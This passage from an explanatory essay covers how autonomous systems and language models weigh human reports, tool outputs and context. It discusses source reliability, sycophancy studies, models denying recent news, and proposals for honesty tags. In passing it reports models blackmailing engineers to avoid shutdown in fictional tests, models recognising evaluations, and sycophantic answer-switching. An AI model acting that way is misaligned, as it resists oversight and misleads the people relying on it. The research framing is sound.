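| 50% | 1.9 | 82% |
| 100% | 1 | 70% |

Even a 10% chance that the second report was copied from the first removes most of its weight. Copies are common. For example, a navigation app and a road agency may both be passing on one supervisor's entry. A message should identify the original observation, who made it and when, so that software can count it once. Independent observers can also make the same mistake, as when two drivers each see cones stacked on the verge and wrongly report a closure.

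Published systems often don't address this problem. In *Language as a Sensor*, Naveen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a robot that multiplies the evidence from every sentence it hears, on the assumption that the sentences are independent once the object's location is fixed. So each time a person repeats "I left my backpack on the table", the robot becomes more certain.

A remote worker's answer also calls for caution when it is based on the car's own video. Glare that hides a sign from the software may hide it from the worker too, so the answer is partly a second reading of the same footage. A road worker standing beside the cones adds much more information because they see the scene directly.

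### Estimating a source's reliability

An operator with a long record of a source's reports and what turned out to be true can estimate the source's reliability by division, as with the 100 nights of ramp notices, but this gives absurd results when the record is short. Suppose a new contractor has reported all four of its closures and has given no false alarms on 30 open nights. The raw false-alarm rate is zero, so the likelihood ratio is infinite, and no camera reading could outweigh the contractor's report. Yet a contractor who gave a false alarm on one open night in ten would have a clean record over 30 nights about 4% of the time.

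A common remedy is to begin with the average of similar sources and treat it as a small imaginary record. Say that other contractors report 80% of their closures and give false alarms on 5% of open nights. The operator can credit the newcomer with 10 imaginary closures, 8 of them reported, and 20 imaginary open nights with one false alarm:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a blockage after a report |
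|---|---|---|---|
| **Before any record** | 8/10 = 80% | 1/20 = 5% | 46% |
| **After 4 closures and 30 open nights** | 12/14 = 86% | 1/50 = 2% | 69% |

The newcomer's first report thus has some weight, and later reports gain weight as the real record outgrows the imaginary one. The imaginary record should be larger when contractors are all much alike, so that the average has more weight, and smaller when some are excellent and others careless, so that the newcomer's own record outweighs the average sooner.

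A source's track record can be misleading. A car that detours after every report collects no evidence of which reports were false, so the contractor's false-alarm rate appears to be zero however accurate its reports are. The operator has to check the reports another way, such as with a roadside camera or by asking the crew the next day. A source's reliability can also change when staff leave or a reporting form is redesigned, which is a reason to give recent reports more weight.

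### How HARPS turns sketches and phrases into likelihoods

People who help a search robot use phrases such as "near the pond", which are less definite than a report that a road is blocked or open. To interpret such a phrase, the robot needs to know how likely a person would be to say it for each place the target could be. *HARPS* (Human-Assisted Robotic Planning and Sensing; Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to work this out for places that the robot's map does not show. In its test scenario, a drone with only a road map searches for a moving target in an area one kilometer square. A person elsewhere watches security cameras and reports what they show, but does not steer the drone.

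The person draws an outline on the map and labels it, for example "Pond". In one case, the drawing had 661 points. The software found the smallest convex shape around them, which had 21 corners, and then removed the least important corners until four were left. The sides of this four-cornered shape define the regions for five phrases: near the landmark, and north, south, east and west of it.

The boundaries between phrases are gradual, because people do not agree exactly on where "east of the pond" begins. Burks, Loefgren and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search*, an earlier version of the work, give the function that produces them, known as softmax:

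$$P(\text{phrase } i\mid s)=\frac{e^{w_i\cdot s+b_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot s+b_j}}$$

Here $s$ is the target's location, and the numbers $w_i$ and $b_i$ set where each phrase applies and how sharply the choice shifts from one phrase to another. Suppose a pond is 200 meters wide and $s$ is the distance in meters east of its center. Let the exponent be 0 for "inside", $0.05(s-100)$ for "east" and $-0.05(s+100)$ for "west". A person would then choose "east" 88% of the time for a target 40 meters beyond the eastern shore, and 12% of the time for a target 40 meters inside it.

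The drone stores many weighted guesses about where the target is. When the person reports "The target is east of the pond", the software multiplies each guess's weight by the probability that the person would say this if the target were there. This raises the weight of the guess beyond the shore by a factor of about seven relative to the guess inside it. "The target is not east of the pond" has the reverse effect, so a camera that shows an empty field is useful too.

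HARPS also allows for mistakes by assuming that a person gives the right answer at a fixed rate and spreading the remaining probability evenly over the wrong answers. As Burks and colleagues acknowledge, this is crude, since when someone wrongly answers "east", the right answer is more likely to be "northeast" than "west".

Later work learns the shapes from people instead. In *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations*, Sitdhipol, Sukprasongdee and colleagues (2025) had 56 online workers judge whether phrases fitted marked spots on maps of Bangkok and Washington. A network trained on the answers did as well on average as rules written by experts and made fewer extreme errors. It also picked up habits that the rules lacked, such as judging "far from" a small building with a recess by the building's overall outline and ignoring the recess.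 For descriptions of an object, *LEGS-POMDP* (2026) uses a simpler method. It scores how well the words match and uses the score to set the likelihood between the false-alarm rate and the hit rate. With rates of 2% and 90%, a half match would give a likelihood of 46%.

### How the robot chooses a question

HARPS plans with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of decisions by an agent that cannot see everything that matters. The software simulates many possible futures from its current belief. Each step combines a movement with either a question or no question. Catching the target earns 100 points, each question subtracts one, and later points count for less. The drone then carries out the combination with the highest expected total.

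A question therefore has to improve the chase enough to justify asking it, just as a system should ask only about facts that change its plan. "Has the target left the road?" can be valuable because, in the simulations, the target averages 20 meters a second on roads and 5 off them, while the drone flies at 15. In some of the simulated futures, the person does not answer.

Each new sketch adds places to ask about but also options for the planner to consider in limited time. Simulated helpers did best when they drew about one sketch a minute. There was no clear best rate for real participants, although the drone failed to catch the target in three of the four sessions with the most sketches.

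### Gains in target search

In 250 simulated trials, help from a simulated person raised the share of targets caught within ten minutes from 63% to 82%. Burks and colleagues then had 36 people each help the drone in three sessions of up to 15 minutes, in a more detailed simulation:

| Help given | Targets caught |
|---|---|
| None (40 runs) | 45% or 47.5% |
| Answers to the drone's questions only | 78% |
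| Volunteered information only | 89% |
| Both | 97% |

The paper's table and text give figures for the drone alone that differ by one run. By either figure, the catch rate roughly doubled with both kinds of help. Part of that gain came from seven security cameras that the participants could watch but the drone could not access, so the study does not show how much a person adds to a robot that can process those feeds itself.

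In an earlier experiment, one real wheeled robot chased another through a mock home. *Collaborative human-autonomy semantic sensing through structured POMDP planning* (Burks, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) reports capture times for five starting positions on two floor plans. On average, the pursuer needed 202 seconds alone, 114 when a person volunteered information, 71 when the person answered its questions, and 50 with both. The experiment had only one human participant, and each average covers five runs.

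In both experiments, combining answers with volunteered information worked best. Answers alone helped more than volunteered information alone in the mock home, but less in the HARPS study. One likely reason is that the HARPS participants answered only 57% of the drone's questions, and some commented that the questions were hard to notice.

Participants who answered more accurately caught their targets sooner, but those who answered more questions did not. Some inaccurate reports still helped. One person placed the target in the wrong sketched area, but the drone flew in roughly the right direction and narrowed the search with follow-up questions. Another knowingly gave false information to steer the drone away from a town it kept searching, because the channel offered no way to tell the drone where to go. A builder who wants truthful reports should give people a separate way to direct the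 system. Otherwise, a frustrated user's attempt to redirect it will look like unreliable reporting in the log.

Sitdhipol and colleagues found a similar benefit in 150 simulated searches for a suspicious bag. With both its own camera and a person's reports, the robot needed 1,054 steps on average, 47.8% fewer than the 2,021 it needed with the camera alone. With only the reports, it needed 1,804. The person saw the bag only when it was in view of a security camera, and the robot's detector could fill in where the person's descriptions were vague.

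### The damage from overconfidence

A true statement can mislead a robot if the software treats it as more precise than it is. Naveen and colleagues tested this in a search for objects missing from a robot's map. Given a sentence like "I left my backpack on the table", their trained language model separates doubt about which table the speaker means from doubt about where on that table the backpack is. They compared it with three methods that asked general-purpose models to estimate the location, and those estimates were far too precise.

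All the methods used the same recorded camera images. The measure was the logarithm of how much more belief the robot placed on the true location than a uniform guess would, so a negative score is worse than having no information:

| Source of information | Camera saw the target (44 runs) | Camera never saw it (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | −0.60 | −5.20 |
| Camera and general-purpose models | −6.22 to −1.85 | −4.89 to −1.15 |
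| Camera and trained language model | 3.77 | 1.65 |

Naveen and colleagues conclude that the robot would have been better off ignoring language than using the overconfident estimates. By this measure, that is true of the 44 runs but not of the other 10, where even a poor estimate beat the camera alone. The conclusion also depends on the measure, because a logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes severely. In the same 44 runs, the overconfident methods placed an average of 5% to 13% of the belief on the true location, compared with 0.6% for the camera alone. Some bad misses in exchange for more direct hits might well be acceptable when a robot is looking for a backpack, but should not be when a car is deciding whether a lane is closed.

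A wrong setting mattered less in HARPS. Burks and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each combination of how accurate people really were and how accurate the robot assumed they were. Results depended on people's real accuracy, while the assumed accuracy had no clear effect apart from a slight advantage to assuming too little. However, 50 runs could easily miss a difference of several points. The drone could also ask again and check with its own camera, which probably kept one overweighted answer from doing lasting harm. A car that relies on a single message and reaches a closed ramp can't correct the mistake in this way.

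HARPS does not learn a person's accuracy during the search. According to Burks and colleagues, an older algorithm called LM-HOP can estimate how accurate people are and how often they are available, but it was built for robots that ask only about their own location.

### The broken-leg case

Calculating the proper weight for a report doesn't make the person who gives it well informed. Psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) describes the classic case for overruling a formula. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the movies tonight, but someone knows that he has just broken his leg. That person should overrule the formula because the fact is certain, almost settles the question, and was missing from the formula's data. Similarly, someone who knows that a ramp will close tonight should overrule a route planner that relies on last month's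 map.

Meehl thought people should rarely overrule formulas. His book also reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinicians with statistical methods, and in nearly all of them the statistical methods did at least as well. Cases like the broken leg, where a person knows something important that the formula leaves out, do occur but are rare, and people who can overrule a formula are tempted to see them too often.

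### People who adjust sales forecasts

Companies test this temptation every month. A program forecasts the sales of each product from past sales, and planners then change the forecast to reflect events it cannot know about, such as a promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with what the companies actually sold. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average, but the kind of adjustment made a large difference:

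| Adjustment | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Large** | Improved accuracy most | Planners risk a large change only with good information |
| **Small** | Often reduced accuracy | Planners tinker, or react to random movements |
| **Downward** | Usually more helpful | Planners are realistic about bad news |
| **Upward** | Much less likely to help, and more often in the wrong direction | Planners share the optimism of the sales staff |

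The reasons in the last column are interpretations by Fildes and Goodwin, who also observed the companies' meetings (*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, 2007). Large adjustments did well because planners had a good reason to make them, so the first interpretation does not justify asking for bigger ones.

In the three companies where adjustments helped, they lowered the average percentage error by only 3.6 points. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the gain would have been over 20 points if the planners had made only their downward adjustments. More than a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction. The 20-point figure should be treated with some caution because a few huge overestimates can dominate an average of percentages. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, a 2006 working paper from the same project, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues report that these companies'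 upward adjustments averaged 57.5% with a median of 20.2%, so some must have been very large.

The working paper also shows that the total number of forecasts overstates the evidence. A retailer supplied about 56,000 of some 66,000 forecasts and adjusted fewer than a tenth of them, while the three manufacturers adjusted roughly 7,100. The retailer's upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%, but its planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, which is deliberately higher than likely sales. An operator can misjudge a road agency in the same way by scoring the agency's estimate of the longest a closure might last as a prediction of when the road will reopen.

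This is a reason to score reopening times separately in a human input channel too, since a contractor may be reliable about closures but too optimistic about when the lanes will reopen. Fildes and Goodwin also recommend that planners record the reason for every adjustment. In their survey, 69% of companies claimed to do this, but none of the four they observed did it effectively. A recorded reason lets the operator find out later whether the person relied on a fact or a hunch.

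### Private information and algorithmic advice

Field data can't show exactly what each planner knew. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong controlled what participants knew in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, using online experiments in which people saw an algorithm's predictions while predicting demand for 20 products. For some products, participants had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

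An invented example shows why a constant weight fails. An algorithm predicts sales of 100 for each of two products. A planner knows that a promotion will bring the first to 140, and has only a vague feeling that the second will sell 80. The planner should choose 140 and 100. Averaging the planner's figures with the algorithm's gives 120 and 90, which underuses good information about the first product and makes a sound prediction for the second worse by mixing in a guess.

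Showing people which factors the algorithm took into account reduced the error by 25%, even when they couldn't see how it worked. Having people depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information reduced the error by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* similarly finds that asking people how much to adjust the algorithm's prediction for information it lacks leads to more accurate predictions than asking for their own forecasts, because those forecasts bring in more random human error.

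Asking this way also prevents an error in the Bayesian update. Suppose a dispatcher considers everything, including how seldom roads close, and puts the chance of a blockage at 70%. If the software treats those 70-to-30 odds as a likelihood ratio and applies them to its own prior of 5%, it gets 11%, because it has counted the rarity of closures twice. To update correctly, the software needs what the dispatcher observed. Otherwise, it should use the 70% as a finished estimate.

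Studies of experts who see an AI system's prediction find related errors. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper on radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own information and ignored the overlap between the two, which is a form of the copied-report mistake. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) traces the low weight mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information, rather than to doubts about the AI. It finds that the best approach is to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to people along with its prediction. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the overlap in its theory by counting only the information that the AI adds to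 what the person already has.

These findings support using software to combine human and machine information, but they do not show that people are unnecessary. A radiologist and an AI system may both be judging the same scan, whereas a worker who has just put out cones has information the car cannot get any other way. Statistical software can also only combine reports whose error rates someone has measured, and a language model that reads the report as plain text may not apply error rates at all.

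To supply what the calculation needs, a reporting form can ask a driver what they saw, where and when, and whether the information came from someone else, rather than "Is Route 9 passable?" The system can use "Cones across both right-hand lanes at milepost 12, seen by me at 10:05 p.m." directly in its update. "I'd avoid Route 9 tonight" is harder to use because it may be based on the same cones, the agency's own notice, or a dislike of the road.

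## When language models believe too much or too little of what they are told

The software in HARPS contains a number for how often its human helper is right, which an engineer can read and change. When a language model receives "The contractor says the ramp is closed", it computes a reply from billions of weights set during training, none of which is a number for how often the contractor is right. The model still responds more strongly to some sources than to others, so it behaves as if it had estimates of their reliability. But nobody chose those estimates, and they can shift with the wording of a message. Here, a model "believes" a statement if it answers and acts as though the statement were true.

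### How training shapes what a model accepts

Developers produce a base model by training it to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions and give answers that human or automated raters score highly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from before, during and after post-training. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B".

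The researchers measured how far the model's own answer was ahead of the suggested one, and how much the sentence reduced that lead, which they call the push. Both are measured in natural log odds. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the suggested answer, B, a probability of 5%, or odds of 18 to 1. A push of 2 divides the odds by about 7.4, leaving 2.4 to 1, so the model keeps its answer. If it had started at 60% and 30%, or 2 to 1, the same push would have made it switch to B. In both cases, the model treats the sentence like evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7.4.

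Base models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", so models learn some ranking of sources from ordinary text. But this ranking is a poor substitute for measuring how often each source is right. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which mentions an option without endorsing it, had at least half as much effect as the professor's statement.

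Post-training made the models' leads about 2 to 20 times larger but changed accuracy on most of the tests by only a few points. The released models therefore changed their answers less often when a suggestion came with the question. A larger lead makes a model less likely to give up a right answer for a bad suggestion, but also less likely to accept a correction to a wrong answer, so changing answers less often does not necessarily show better judgment.

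Post-training also made models more likely to abandon their answers when a user disagreed. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, but released models abandoned 6% to 52% of even the correct answers they held most firmly. When the reply was "I think the answer is B", with B a wrong answer, post-trained models switched to B on 61% to 100% of questions. The same sentence placed before the question changed 12% to 52% of answers.

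Yao and colleagues tested mainly small models, which had to answer with a single letter. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both the correct answers that models abandon after a challenge and the wrong ones they correct, and finds that the balance between the two depends on how much the model may write before answering. Even a challenge that contains no information can lead a model to correct itself if it has room to reason. An agent that receives an objection during a task should therefore work through it before changing its plan.

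### Statements that contradict what a model learned

An early benchmark, *ClashEval* (2024), gave models documents that contradicted their own answers. Sometimes the document was right and sometimes the model was:

| Model | Adopted false context | Adopted true context | Kept its own wrong answer despite true context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% | 5% |
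| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 86% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% | 6% |

When the context was false, models that did not adopt it mostly kept their own correct answer. When the context was true, the few answers that did not adopt it matched neither the context nor the model's own answer. All of these models are obsolete, but two of them show that a model can resist false statements without rejecting more true ones. GPT-4o and Claude Opus accepted true context equally often, but Claude Opus adopted false context only about half as often as GPT-4o.

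Newer models can accept what they are told even more readily. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions about creative works and similar subjects, each preceded by a false statement such as the wrong name for a film's director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false statement 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Some of the works were obscure, and a model that has not learned who directed a film has good reason to accept the only answer it is given.

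In another condition, the model first answered from memory and then read that a new source disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 now followed the false statement 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Answering first made these models less likely to follow the false statement, whereas Yao and colleagues found that a suggestion had more effect after the model had answered. The studies used different models and wording, and in Jeripity Venkata's the rate in the first condition was already so high that it could hardly rise. A builder can't tell without testing whether a late correction will have more or less effect than an early one.

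In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, models also resisted false statements more when the fact was well known. After committing to an answer, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false statement for 84.6% of the least popular subjects and 53.8% of the most popular. The task's wording mattered even more. The models followed the document nearly 100% of the time when told to answer only from it, but 6% to 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. An instruction like "use your own judgment" could therefore make an agent discount a warning that its developer wanted it to heed.

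Human input channels mostly carry facts that change, and models may be less likely to accept these. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the most consistent predictor of context failing to persuade a model was whether the fact changes over time. Jeripity Venkata measured change by how often people had edited the relevant database entries, and found no such effect for the stable facts in that study. A model will probably accept a company's payroll schedule, since its training data is unlikely to have included a conflicting one. News that a famous official has left office, however, contradicts many documents the model learned from.

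### Mistaken users and faulty tools

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it gives too much weight to a user's opinion, and they often attribute this to training that rewards pleasing answers. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) offer a different explanation in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They base it partly on tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. They took questions the models had answered correctly and added a claim that a plausible wrong answer was right.

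The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often as its stated record of accuracy improved. Telling the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer made little difference. If they had mainly been trying to please the user, they should have agreed less when the user would not see the answer.

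Models were especially likely to follow a result from a lookup tool, but most were nearly as likely to follow it when the user merely said the tool had returned it. In the payroll example, the agent might believe a colleague who writes "the monitor shows no jobs" almost as readily as it would believe the monitor itself, so it should run the check again if it can.

In a further experiment, half of the suggestions were true and corrected an answer that the model had gotten wrong. Shapira and colleagues compared how often each model adopted suggestions overall:

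| Model | Suggestion from the user | Suggestion from a credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

If true and false suggestions count equally in these averages, Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the true corrections from credible sources, and Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the false ones. Neither model is well suited to a channel in which some messages are wrong, though a test that measured only sycophancy would favor Opus 5.

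Simple remedies didn't separate the two behaviors. Prompts that warned models only about deferring to users also made them less willing to follow credible sources. In two small open models, setting to zero 1,000 weights that supported deference to users reduced sycophancy and left general abilities largely intact, but the models also accepted fewer valid corrections from experts, reference works and tools. When weights were selected for their role in following reliable sources instead, about a third were the same ones. The mechanisms evidently overlap only partly, so more targeted training might still separate them.

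Agents also trust their tools too much. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with corrupted results from a web search, a second AI agent and a program that runs code. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the corrupted results from each tool, and 68% of those from web search. They sometimes questioned a result or even stated the right answer in their reasoning. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found that more capable models deferred more completely to a specialized classification program.

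Models do better when they have some evidence of their own. In *ToolGate* (2026), agents answered questions about images using tools. In 43 of the 309 cases (13.9%) where the agent was initially right and the tool was wrong, the agent changed to a wrong answer.

In the 14-model study, agents asked to verify results adopted corrupted ones less often for all three tools, and stayed largely as accurate when the tools were right. Labels stating a source's reliability helped somewhat with web search. But if an operator has measured a source's hit and false-alarm rates, it is safer to have ordinary software calculate the probability and give it to the model, for example as "There is a 70% chance that the ramp is closed."

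### Denying recent events

Models that accept false statements about the past may still reject true reports of current events. The United States captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. When *WIRED* asked several AI services about the capture hours later, ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that any claims of it came from misinformation. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) describes this test and a later one that the *Review* ran.

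The training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, so it would have contained no report of the capture whether or not it happened. The lack of a report was therefore no evidence against the capture, just as the off-duty road observer's silence is no evidence that the road is open. The model could properly have answered that its information ended in 2024 and that it needed to search.

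Some models decline to answer in this situation. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asked models about events after their training data ended and found that the share of questions they declined ranged from 13% for Gemma 3-4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Declining is better than denying the event, but an agent that has received a warning still has to decide what to do.

Several documented cases show what a model could have checked and whether new information helped:

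| Case | What the model denied or doubted | What it could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT, January 2026** | Maduro's capture | News on the web | Answered correctly two days later, after searching |
| **Gemini 3, November 2025** | That the year was 2025 | Nothing at first, because it was offline | Accepted the date once it had live information |
| **Gemini 2.5, April 2025** | Timestamps from 2025 | The user, or another clock | Apologized, but still described April 2025 as about a year away |
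| **Gemini 3 Pro, February 2026** | News from 2025 and 2026 | Search results, which it already had | Called the results simulated in its reasoning, but usually answered reasonably |

In the November case, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Gemini 3 a day before its release, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accused him of trickery. Gemini 2.5 blamed the timestamps on a faulty computer clock, according to a user's post, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. An agent that made this mistake could discard a current log or misread when a warning expires.

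CJR argues that ChatGPT's problem was a poor decision about when to search, rather than old training data. That explanation is plausible because OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in the two days between the tests. But the second test doesn't prove it, because coverage of the event had grown and OpenAI could have changed the rules that trigger a search.

The February case shows that searching may not be enough. A user's post, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, quotes reasoning in which Gemini 3 Pro called accurate search results "almost certainly simulated". The prompt gave the correct date, 12 February 2026, but the model took this as further evidence that the scenario was invented.

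Search can also return false claims. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sources. Chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by foreign states, but AI summaries above search results did worse. The British fact-checking organization Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated misinformation both before and after it published articles on the claims. A correct source on the web helps only if the model finds it and gives it enough weight.

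An application should therefore give the model today's date and the date its training data ends, and tell it to expect unfamiliar events between the two. If a warning depends on public news, the application can run the search itself rather than let the model decide whether to search. A developer can also check what year a model assumes by default. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) does this by asking about recurring events. For example, a model that names PyeongChang as the latest Winter Olympics host implies that the year is between 2018 and 2021.

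### Real warnings that look like tests

In its reasoning in February, Gemini doubted the news and wrote that it appeared to be undergoing a test of how it handled future scenarios. That suspicion has some basis, because developers do test models with invented situations. Anthropic, for instance, has placed models in fictional dilemmas where some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Drew reports in *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They're Being Tested* that models are getting better at recognizing evaluations.

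A real warning can resemble these tests. Dana's payroll note has a named employee, a deadline and a database change that could do serious harm, much like a scenario a tester might write. The model cannot tell them apart with certainty, because the text of both could be identical.

The Gemini post is weak evidence of how suspicion affects behavior, because it gives one person's examples and doesn't compare answers given with and without suspicion. The user reports that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer but spent a lot of time on elaborate hypotheses. A commenter wonders whether training against prompt injection made the model so distrustful, but offers no test of the idea.

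The effect probably depends on what the message asks for. If an agent takes Dana's note for a test, waiting is still the safe response. But suppose a fire dispatcher asks a building's control agent to unlock every door. The agent might refuse if it suspects a staged security test, because an attacker would ask for the same thing.

Testers worry about the opposite problem, that a model will behave well because it recognizes a test and then behave badly in real use. Some therefore try to make their invented facts more believable. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained small models to accept any statement placed between special markers. For each of thousands of false facts, they generated articles and other documents that treated it as true, then trained the model to produce those documents when given the marked fact.

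On simple questions, the original model acted on a new false fact without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The trained models were still easier to talk out of a false fact than models trained on that fact alone. An early attempt to use the method for safety tests did not help, because small models often acted as if they believed an ordinary prompt anyway.

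The original model's answers often agreed with a fact but named its source, which counted as a failure, so its low score doesn't mean that it rejected the other 91% of the facts. In a human input channel, "According to Dana, payroll is running until 18:00" is a better answer than the same claim without a source, because someone can check it. A builder should not copy a training method that removes the attribution.

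### Promises never to lie to a model

Some researchers have proposed that developers never lie in certain messages to models. *Being honest with AIs*, a post by Lukas Finnveden on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, discusses negotiations with future AI systems whose goals may differ from people's. For example, a company might offer a model something it wants in return for evidence that the model has dangerous goals. A model that has seen many fake offers would have little reason to accept a real one.

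Finnveden suggests three promises, which a company could combine:

| Promise | How it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| **No deception about deals** | The company never fakes offers of cooperation or situations much like them. | Researchers can't test how models respond to fake offers. |
| **Honesty string** | The company chooses a sequence of characters and never lies to a model in a context where it has presented that string. | Researchers must leave the string out of invented scenarios. |
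| **Compensation** | The company tries to make up for harm a model suffers by helping people, especially if they deceived it. | The company must keep records and may owe something later. |

Developers could still use decoys and most invented scenarios under these promises. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, turns the string into a pair of tags around the statements that the company vouches for. Only designated administrators could use the tags. The company would train its models to recognize the tags and would filter them out of everyone else's messages. It would also log every authorized use and publish a compliance report each quarter.

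#### Whether a model could believe the promise

A company could also lie about its honesty policy, since it controls most of what a model sees. Finnveden proposes making the promise publicly and early, so that later models learn from years of public discussion, which would be hard to fake convincingly. Forethought would add internal records to the training data and forbid the company to remove examples of violations. This makes deception harder, but a model would still depend on its developer to supply the evidence.

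Finnveden knows of no cryptographic scheme that a language model could use to verify a secret key by itself. The model would have to rely on an outside program and trust that nobody had tampered with it.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs* objects that when the stakes are high, good faith is not enough and an agreement needs a contract with real consequences. The commenter accepts that a public promise partly meets this need because breaking it would damage the company's reputation. Finnveden concedes that compensation would need a cap, so it might not persuade a model that could gain far more by refusing to cooperate.

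#### What testers would lose

Researchers learn about models by putting them in many strange situations, and every situation they agree not to fake leaves a gap in their knowledge. Finnveden replies that they can still test models with fake opportunities to seize power. If those tests reveal nothing, either the model is safe or the deception isn't working. If the deception isn't working, researchers would do better to make the model an honest offer than to try another trick.

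A harder conflict arises for models that must withstand every possible input, including false statements between honesty tags. Both proposals let testers lie between the tags to a model that has learned not to trust the tags, but the company can then no longer use them to communicate credibly with that model. Forethought also acknowledges that teaching models about the policy could make experiments harder for outside researchers, who might need special access to a different version.

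#### If the tags leak

Publishing the tags would give models more evidence that the policy is real, but it would also show liars what to imitate. Forethought leaves the choice open. Its proposal relies mainly on the filter for protection, so someone who learned the tags would still have to get them past it. The filter would also have to catch near copies, such as tags with different spacing or capitalization, unless the model could reliably tell them from the real ones.

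If a working copy got through, it would be worse than an ordinary false message because the model would have learned to give it unusual weight. Sutradhar and Roger's results suggest how strong that effect could be, at least in small models. The company could fix the filter on its own service, but nobody can impose a filter on every copy of a model whose weights are public. Forethought says models should learn how weak enforcement is in such cases.

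Honesty tags would also do little for everyday warnings. Forethought intends them for rare use and does not want models to read their absence as a sign of deception. The promise also covers only deliberate lies, so an administrator who wrongly believed that payroll had finished could say so between the tags without breaking it. For Dana's note, an up-to-date status page that the agent can check would be more useful.

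### A test for both kinds of error

A developer who measures only how often a model accepts false messages can get a perfect score from a model that accepts nothing. The test therefore has to include true messages too. In this invented example, a developer adds an instruction to be skeptical and tests an agent on 1,000 messages, 950 true and 50 false, the mix it is likely to meet in use:

| | True messages accepted | False messages accepted | Total errors |
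|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the instruction** | 931 of 950 (98%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 64 |
| **After the instruction** | 570 of 950 (60%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 395 |

The instruction stops the agent from accepting 30 false messages but causes it to reject another 361 true ones. The instruction is worth keeping only if accepting a false message is more than 12 times as harmful as rejecting a true one. A simple average of the two accuracy rates would hide this tradeoff because it rises from 54% to 65%.

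The true and false messages should have similar senders, wording and subjects, so that the agent can't pass by learning that all false messages sound strange. But the evidence must differ in some way, or the agent has no basis for accepting one message and rejecting the other. To create this difference, the developer can vary the source's record, add a second independent report, or provide a tool that reveals the truth. Shapira and colleagues argue that the right standard is whether the evidence available at the time justified the change, because a reliable source is sometimes wrong. The score should distinguish an agent that made an error by trusting a good source from one that believed an unsupported guess. It should also record whether the agent ran an available check.

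For news, the developer also needs events the model did not learn about in training. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes one way to choose them. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini what it knew about 20 events and dropped the 12 it reported knowing. They then asked it to judge false claims about the other eight and to give its basis for each verdict. Their final set had 240 false claims and 40 true ones. A program that rejected every claim would be right on 86% of that set, which is another reason to report the two rates separately. The selection relied on the model's account of what it knew, so some events may have been in its training data.

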